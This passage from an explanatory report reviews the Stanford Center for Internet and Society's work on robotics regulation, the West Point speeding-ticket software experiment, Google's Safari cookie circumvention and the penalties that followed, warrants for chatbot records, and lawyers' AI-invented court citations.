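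State legislatures made mistakes too. Nevada's first law on self-driving cars, passed in 2011, defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that it covered cars already on sale with automatic crash avoidance. The state had to replace the definition after commentators pointed this out.

Calo's remedy was a small commission of engineers and lawyers. It would fund basic research, advise agencies and legislatures, and file briefs in court cases about complex machines. It would not make rules, at least at first.

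Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* objected that advisory agencies tend not to stay advisory. Calo's own paper supports this worry. One of his precedents was the Federal Radio Commission, which grew into the FCC, and he wanted "the kernel of an agency" that could eventually regulate robotics. Such growth might be useful, but anyone who opposes regulating robots has good reason to oppose the commission too.

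Critics also thought it would duplicate existing work. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) pointed out that the paper did not mention the National Robotics Initiative or the robotics caucuses in Congress. Calo conceded that existing bodies could manage in theory. For instance, the White House science office had employed a roboticist. But he thought scattered expertise would make less sense if robots became as important as cars or railroads.

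The Toyota case can support either side, since NHTSA did get its answer by borrowing another agency's engineers. Smith's doubts in 2026 about NHTSA's capacity suggest that the shortage Calo described has lasted. Hiring more engineers at NHTSA would be a simpler way to fix that shortage than creating a new commission.

### The Nevada officials at Stanford

In November 2012 CIS held a panel called "How an (Autonomous Driving) Bill Becomes Law," which Smith moderated. According to Hauert (2012), in *Stanford hosts panel on making autonomous cars legal*, the speakers included Marilyn Dondero Loop, chair of the Nevada assembly's transportation committee; Bruce Breslow and Troy Dillard, director and deputy director of the state's motor vehicles department; and David Estrada, Google's legal director.

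By then Nevada had passed its law and issued a test license plate for Google's cars, so the officials' presence is not evidence that CIS influenced the state. The panel could more plausibly have taught other states how Nevada had done it. CIS released a video, but there is no record of a legislator elsewhere using it. The panel was also rather one-sided. Google had lobbied for the Nevada law and has given money to CIS, and no speaker came from a consumer or road safety group.

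### We Robot and the speeding ticket experiment

The second annual We Robot conference took place at Stanford on April 8 and 9, 2013. Calo chaired it, but the conference did not belong to CIS. Boing Boing's *Robots and the law* (2014) corrected its account of a later meeting to say that Michael Froomkin was the organizer and that the conference was not at Stanford every year.

Robohub's *We Robot* (2013) describes a program that ranged from patents to autonomous weapons. Anderson, Matthew Waxman and Peter Asaro were on the autonomous weapons panel. Curtis Karnow, a judge, spoke on applying traditional tort theory to machine learning. Smith asked whether selling products such as driverless cars gives a company "longer and higher" legal duties, according to a news story in Stanford CIS's *Rise of robots means rethinking our laws*. Diana Marina Cooper proposed governing open robots through licenses.

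Open robots also came up in the session on intellectual property. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reported that one panelist, Christian Hicks, warned that manufacturers could use copyright law to stop customers and competitors from accessing a robot's software. Calo's proposed immunity would not remove this obstacle, because the manufacturer in this case wants to keep the robot closed.

The paper "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" tested what happens when programmers turn a simple law into software. Lisa Shay, John Nelson and Greg Conti of the military academy at West Point wrote it with Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Samford University in Alabama. CIS hosted the paper but did not do the research.

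The researchers took the speed of a Toyota Prius over an hour-long commute and matched it with realistic speed limits. They gave this data to 52 programmers, who each had to work alone to write a program that counted violations and issued mock tickets. The programmers, computer science students at West Point, had two weeks, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Some had to implement "the letter of the law." Others also received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked.

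Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?* recounts that some programs issued no tickets, while another issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. The researchers later wrote that a typical driver could get more than 500 tickets in a one-hour trip.

The programs disagreed even though they all used the same speeds and limits. A speed limit does not specify whether ten readings in a row above it are one offense or ten, or whether speeding for longer is worse. Police officers rarely face these questions, because they see only a moment of each trip, and they usually ignore the first five or ten miles per hour. A programmer whose code monitors a car continuously has to answer them in advance. The Prius also drifted over the limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit, so a program with no tolerance would punish a driver who was trying to obey the law.

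Some of the variation probably came from the experiment's design, because the students had no legal training and did not all receive the same instructions. The experiment also used data from a single commute. It therefore does not show that software can never apply a traffic law. A legislature could settle many of these questions by writing a more detailed law, but if it does not, the programmer who chooses the tolerance is making policy. For that reason, the researchers warned against leaving such choices to outside contractors and recommended a standards body and code that the public can inspect.

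Even a more detailed law would not settle whether perfect enforcement is desirable. Practical Ethics distinguished between a program that gets the facts wrong and one that gets them right but allows no discretion. Better programming can fix only the first. Robohub reported that when the researchers asked the students whether they would drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who would agree if she could write in an exception for herself.

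### Who picked up the work

The events and posts reached robotics readers mainly through Robohub, a robot news site that streamed We Robot live and republished material from the CIS blog. The 15 most recent entries on Robohub's *CIS Blog* page include posts on Tesla's testing in California and on a fatal Uber crash, but nine of the 15 carry the name of another outlet, such as the BBC or the *Los Angeles Times*. Robohub's *A horse of a different color* (2014) reproduces the first three paragraphs of Calo's 2014 essay and links to Slate. Robohub gave the center more exposure, though readers often saw only an excerpt of something published elsewhere. Calo also generated some of the attention himself by sending his article on internet law to Boing Boing.

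A few journalists went further and adopted Calo's arguments. In a story excerpted in Stanford CIS's *Regulate the Robots*, the writer agreed that not every robot maker should be responsible for its creations and used Calo's case for open platforms to explain why. Another writer, in Stanford CIS's *Why the U.S. might just need a Federal Commission on Robots*, endorsed the commission. Both gave Calo's affiliation as the University of Washington, although he first made the argument about open platforms while at CIS.

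There is no known case of an agency or legislature relying on the immunity article, the commission paper or the speeding experiment.

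## Privacy and AI: from browser tracking to chatbot records

In February 2012 Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford graduate student and CIS student fellow, showed that Google was tracking people whose browsers were supposed to block tracking. Google changed its conduct, and governments collected fines.

### How a hidden form got past Safari

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Advertisers use third-party cookies, which come from a company other than the site in the address bar. An advertiser can read its cookie on every site that carries its ads, and so build a record of what the visitor looks at. Apple's Safari was the only major browser that blocked third-party cookies by default.

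The block had exceptions. Safari would accept a third party's cookie if the browser had just submitted a form to that company, and a company with one cookie in place could add others. Mayer explained how Google used both exceptions in Web Policy's *Safari Trackers* (2012), a post on his own blog:

1. An ad from DoubleClick, Google's advertising network, loaded an invisible frame on the page.
2. The frame sent the browser to google.com, which checked whether the user was signed in, and then back to DoubleClick.
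3. In other browsers, DoubleClick simply set a cookie. It sent Safari an empty form instead, with a script that submitted the form without a click.
4. Safari treated this like any other submitted form and accepted the cookie.
5. Because DoubleClick now had a cookie in place, Safari also accepted its main tracking cookie.

Mayer sent DoubleClick's server 400 browser identifiers and confirmed that it sent the form specifically to Safari. He found Google's code on the homepages of 39 of the 500 most popular American websites, probably an undercount because many sites show fewer ads on their homepages than on inner pages. After he read the *New York Times* site in a fresh copy of Safari, Google's ad settings listed interests inferred from that browsing, which showed that the tracking cookie was working.

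Three smaller advertising companies did much the same. One, Vibrant Media, used a file named "safari.jsp". Another, PointRoll, copied a web developer's sample code so closely that its script contained the sample's bug.

Google wanted the first cookie for its "+1" button, so that ads could show which of a user's friends had liked something. The tracking cookie was probably an unintended side effect, according to a technical account by the EFF, a digital rights group. Google said that it had not anticipated the effect and that the code served signed-in users who had chosen personalized ads. In a follow-up that CIS cross-posted, Mayer (2012) replied that the form affected every Safari user, with or without a Google account, and that Google opted new account holders into the feature by default.

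### The news report and the penalties

The *Wall Street Journal* broke the story on February 17, 2012, the day Mayer published. Its technical adviser, Ashkan Soltani, had checked the finding independently. On a test computer, he found the code in ads on 22 of the top 100 websites, according to *Google's iPhone Tracking*, the Benton Institute's summary of the newspaper's report. Google disabled the code after the newspaper contacted it.

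Google also deleted a sentence from a help page. According to CJR's *The WSJ Exposes Google's Tracking Hack* (2012), Google had told Safari users there that keeping the browser's default settings "effectively accomplishes the same thing" as opting out of Google's advertising cookie.

The federal case depended on that sentence. In October 2011 Google had settled charges over its social network Buzz with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. The settlement barred Google from misrepresenting how far people could control the collection of their information. The FTC now charged that the help page had violated this ban. In August 2012 it announced a $22.5 million penalty, then its largest for violating an FTC order. One of the five commissioners voted against the deal because Google denied liability. A federal judge approved it that November.

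The states alleged more broadly that bypassing the block itself broke their consumer protection and computer privacy laws, regardless of the help page's contents. In November 2013 Google settled with 37 states and the District of Columbia for $17 million, according to the Nevada Attorney General's *Attorney General Masto Joins $17 Million Multistate Settlement With Google* (2013). Google also promised not to override a browser's cookie settings in this way again without consent, except to deal with fraud, security or technical problems.

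### Was it only an outdated help page?

Google said in its defense that it had written the help page in 2009, two years before the FTC order and a year before Apple changed how Safari handled cookies. Szoka and Manne, who led two think tanks skeptical of the case, argued that the FTC was punishing a statement "that was true when made". They said companies will explain less about privacy if they must monitor every change in a rival's software. Ryan Radia of the Competitive Enterprise Institute added that the FTC had not alleged that Google knew or should have known the page was wrong, as eWeek's *Google $22.5M Settlement With FTC Over Privacy Criticized by Industry Group* (2012) reported.

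David Vladeck, the FTC's consumer protection director, had little patience with this excuse. According to the Benton Institute's *Google Will Pay $22.5 Million to Settle FTC Charges*, he pointed to other privacy violations that Google had said it didn't know about, such as its Street View cars collecting personal data. That is a reason to distrust Google's excuses in general, but it does not address the help page.

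The states replied, more convincingly, that Google had actively circumvented the setting its page told people to rely on. Google's own code set the first cookie, through a form it sent only to Safari, though a change by Apple may explain why the tracking cookie could follow. The engineers who wrote the workaround obviously knew about Safari's block, and the company could have checked what it was telling Safari users.

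The critics had a stronger point about the size of the fine. In the FTC's *Statement of the Commission* (2012), the majority acknowledged that the complaint did not allege significant revenue or a long violation, but defended the sum as a warning to every company under an FTC order. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog thought the fine was far too small, and its privacy director said in *Google To Pay Record $22.5 Million To Settle With FTC* that Google probably spent more on employee lunches.

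### How far the study was the center's

CIS can fairly claim some of the credit for the study, but not all of it. News reports credited the study jointly to CIS and Stanford's Security Lab, where Mayer also worked, and Stanford CIS's press item *Google and Others Tracking Safari Browser Users* repeats the joint credit. But Mayer published the study on a personal blog, and a ProPublica story, reprinted in eSchool News as *How a lone grad student scooped the government* (2012), said he had caught Google "in his spare time". When another outlet described Mayer only as a researcher and graduate student at the law school, CIS added "CIS Student Fellow" in brackets to its excerpt, *Google Fine For Safari Privacy Evasion Would Be 'Appropriate,' Researcher Says*.

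There is strong evidence that the study changed Google's behavior. Google had run the code since June 2011 and stopped in mid-February 2012, once a newspaper asked about Mayer's finding. A court opinion in a private lawsuit over the cookies, which CYRILLA reproduces, also cites Mayer's post and retells its account of the hidden form.

Its effect on the federal fine is harder to establish, because the FTC disputed the claim that Mayer had "scooped" it. The agency's spokeswoman wrote to ProPublica (2012) that investigations are secret, so outsiders could not know when the FTC had learned of the problem. She did not say that the FTC had found the cookies first. Mayer, who worked closely with the agency, also asked for a correction, saying the claim was not adequately supported. ProPublica refused, noting that he was in any case the first to tell the public.

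Mayer's evidence and the publicity around it probably led to the penalty, or at least hastened it. But the FTC also needed the Buzz order, which Google was accused of breaking and which had resulted from an earlier complaint by the privacy group EPIC.

### Searching for a person by their prompts

Riana Pfefferkorn's recent posts concern the conversations that AI companies store. In October 2025, *Forbes* reported on the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, and Pfefferkorn responded on the CIS blog that week.

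The warrant came from an investigation into child abuse sites on the dark web. The sites' administrator told an undercover agent that he used ChatGPT, and sent the agent some of his prompts and the answers. The government did not know who he was, so it asked OpenAI to find the account behind those prompts. It also asked for the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations, and OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet in response.

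To get an ordinary warrant, investigators show a judge probable cause to believe that a particular person's records contain evidence, and the company searches that person's account. With a "reverse" warrant, investigators start with something a person did, such as typing certain words, and have the company identify who did it. The search can sweep in people whom nobody had reason to suspect. Pfefferkorn's *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* gives the example of a demand for everyone who had googled the address of a burned building, which might identify the arsonist, but also party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

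Pfefferkorn thought the OpenAI warrant was acceptable. It sought a single account, whose user had entered one specific prompt and received two long, distinctive answers, so a false match was very unlikely. The agent's chats had also already tied the user to the crime. She worried about later warrants with vaguer prompts. She asked whether prosecutors would look for friendly judges, and whether OpenAI would resist a warrant based on prompts about a protest or an abortion.

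Under OpenAI's policy, a request had to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerned, which would seem to rule out a broad search. But the company had shown that it could search for a prompt. Google's experience with location records suggests how quickly demand can grow. Warrants for data on everyone who had been near a crime scene grew to over a quarter of all the warrants Google received in the United States. Google then changed how it stored the data so that it could no longer answer them. OpenAI reported only 71 government requests for user data in the second half of 2024, but that was twice as many as in the first half.

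### Does communications privacy law cover chatbots?

Mailyn Fidler, who was teaching a course on the digital Fourth Amendment at Harvard Law School, read the post and invited Pfefferkorn to speak. Pfefferkorn gave the guest lecture on March 31, 2026, and turned part of it into a second post. This is a small but clear example of a teacher using the post, though *Forbes* deserves some of the credit for finding the warrant.

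The lecture covered the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law that governs when companies must give customers' communications to the police. Congress wrote it for services that carry messages or that store and process data for the public. Chatbots fit the law awkwardly because the user isn't talking to another person.

Pfefferkorn, in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argued that it does not matter that a chatbot user is communicating with a computer. Website visitors are too, and courts have treated those exchanges as electronic communications for over 20 years. They have also treated search queries and the text people type into web forms as "contents", the category with the most protection. On that reasoning, prompts and answers are both contents, and the government would need a warrant, not just a subpoena, to obtain either.

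She found some support in the OpenAI warrant, since the agent's affidavit cited the act. She admitted that the agent might have reused a template for email warrants, in which case the citation is weak evidence of federal policy. The comparison with websites is the better argument because it does not depend on guessing the agent's reasoning. The FBI had also obtained a warrant for a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot, but the document was sealed and its legal basis was unknown.

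Even if the act applies, a reverse search may still be unlawful. Georgetown professor Paul Ohm argued that the act probably does not authorize reverse searches and that they probably violate the Fourth Amendment. The Supreme Court was about to hear *Chatrie*, a case on location searches, but Pfefferkorn doubted that the ruling would settle the matter for AI, since lower courts had read the Court's last major digital privacy decision narrowly. She therefore put much of her hope in the companies, which can refuse broad demands or keep less data. That protection is fragile because a company can change its policy at any time.

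### The federal prosecutions

Pfefferkorn has also studied how criminal law applies to AI-generated images of child abuse. The question is difficult because the First Amendment protects some of these images but not others. In *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, which summarizes an earlier paper, Pfefferkorn (2024) classed faked sexual images of teenage girls as unprotected. She also predicted that online platforms would report all AI-generated images of child abuse, legal or not, and overload a reporting system that already received more than 30 million reports a year.

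The choice of charge mattered in a Wisconsin prosecution. Judge James Peterson held that the First Amendment generally protects possessing obscene material at home, unless it is "actual child pornography". But he let the charges of producing and distributing the images go to trial, as The New York Times reported in *AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are flooding the Internet* (2025).

According to Stanford CIS, Pfefferkorn and Cyndie Demeocq of the University of Edinburgh released a paper in 2026 on 71 federal criminal cases involving AI and such material, filed around the country from 2022 to 2025. The paper moves the discussion from what the Constitution might allow to what prosecutors have charged. It cannot measure how common the crime is, because it leaves out state prosecutions and offenses that never led to a federal charge.

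### Fake citations and the California rules

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, and lawyers have cited them. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025), published on the CIS blog, tallies who was doing this.

Pfefferkorn started with a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar. She took the American entries from June 2023 to early October 2025, kept those involving lawyers or paralegals and removed three errors, which left 114 cases. She then read the court orders to identify the lawyer at fault and looked up the firm's size. Some cases involved several firms, so the total was 129 firms and government offices.

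| Size of firm | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50% |
| 2–25 lawyers | 51 | 40% |
| 26–100 lawyers | 4 | 3% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5% |
| Government | 2 | 2% |

The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56% of the cases and the defense in 31%. The AI tool was named in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT. Products from Westlaw and LexisNexis, which lawyers buy specifically for legal research, also appeared.

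These figures describe the lawyers who got caught, but they do not show that small firms are more careless. That would require knowing what share of court filings comes from small firms, and Pfefferkorn noted that small and solo practices dominate the profession. Large firms may also have more staff to catch a fake citation before it reaches a judge. Similarly, the ChatGPT figure may only reflect how many lawyers use ChatGPT. The cases are also not all independent, since one family lawyer accounted for four of them in 30 days.

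She had set aside the most troubling number in the same download, 160 American cases in which people without a lawyer had filed documents containing AI errors. That is more than all the lawyers' cases combined, and warnings from bar associations will not reach people who represent themselves.

The count became outdated almost immediately, as Pfefferkorn had warned. By May 2026, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had identified more than 1,000 filings with invented citations (*Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*). An online casebook on professional responsibility nevertheless includes Pfefferkorn's analysis and credits it to CIS. But when Bloomberg Law interviewed her about the problem in December 2025, it mentioned only her job at Stanford's AI institute, according to Bloomberg Government's copy of the article, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked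 Judges* (2025).

Pfefferkorn mentioned the study again when she posted about her May 2026 comment to the State Bar of California. The duties she proposed on deepfake evidence would also apply to lawyers who fail to challenge fake evidence submitted by the other side.

The revised draft shows no sign that the committee took this up, and the State Bar of California's summary of the changes does not mention deepfakes. According to the bar, the candor rule did not change after the first round of comments. The revised competence rule would require lawyers to use professional judgment about everything they put into an AI tool and get out of it. But that covers a lawyer's own use of AI, and a lawyer who accepts a faked recording from a client may not have used any.

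In a letter of August 22, 2025, the California Supreme Court asked the bar to consider the rule changes. The post appeared almost two months later, so the study of court filings did not prompt them either.

### Testimony by affiliates

Other affiliates have taken privacy arguments directly to Congress while working for other universities, as Smith did with automated driving. In 2015, Woodrow Hartzog testified on data breach law and warned against a federal law that would protect people less than state laws already did. The Congress he addressed passed no national breach law. Hartzog taught at Samford University, but one press item on the CIS site mistakenly places his law school at Stanford, probably because the names are similar.

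Danielle Citron, then at Boston University, told a House hearing in October 2019 that online platforms should keep their immunity under Section 230 only if they take reasonable steps against illegal uses of their services. Her proposal required Congress to rewrite a law that the platforms valued highly, whereas Hartzog had mainly wanted Congress to avoid doing harm. Congress did not adopt her condition that session.
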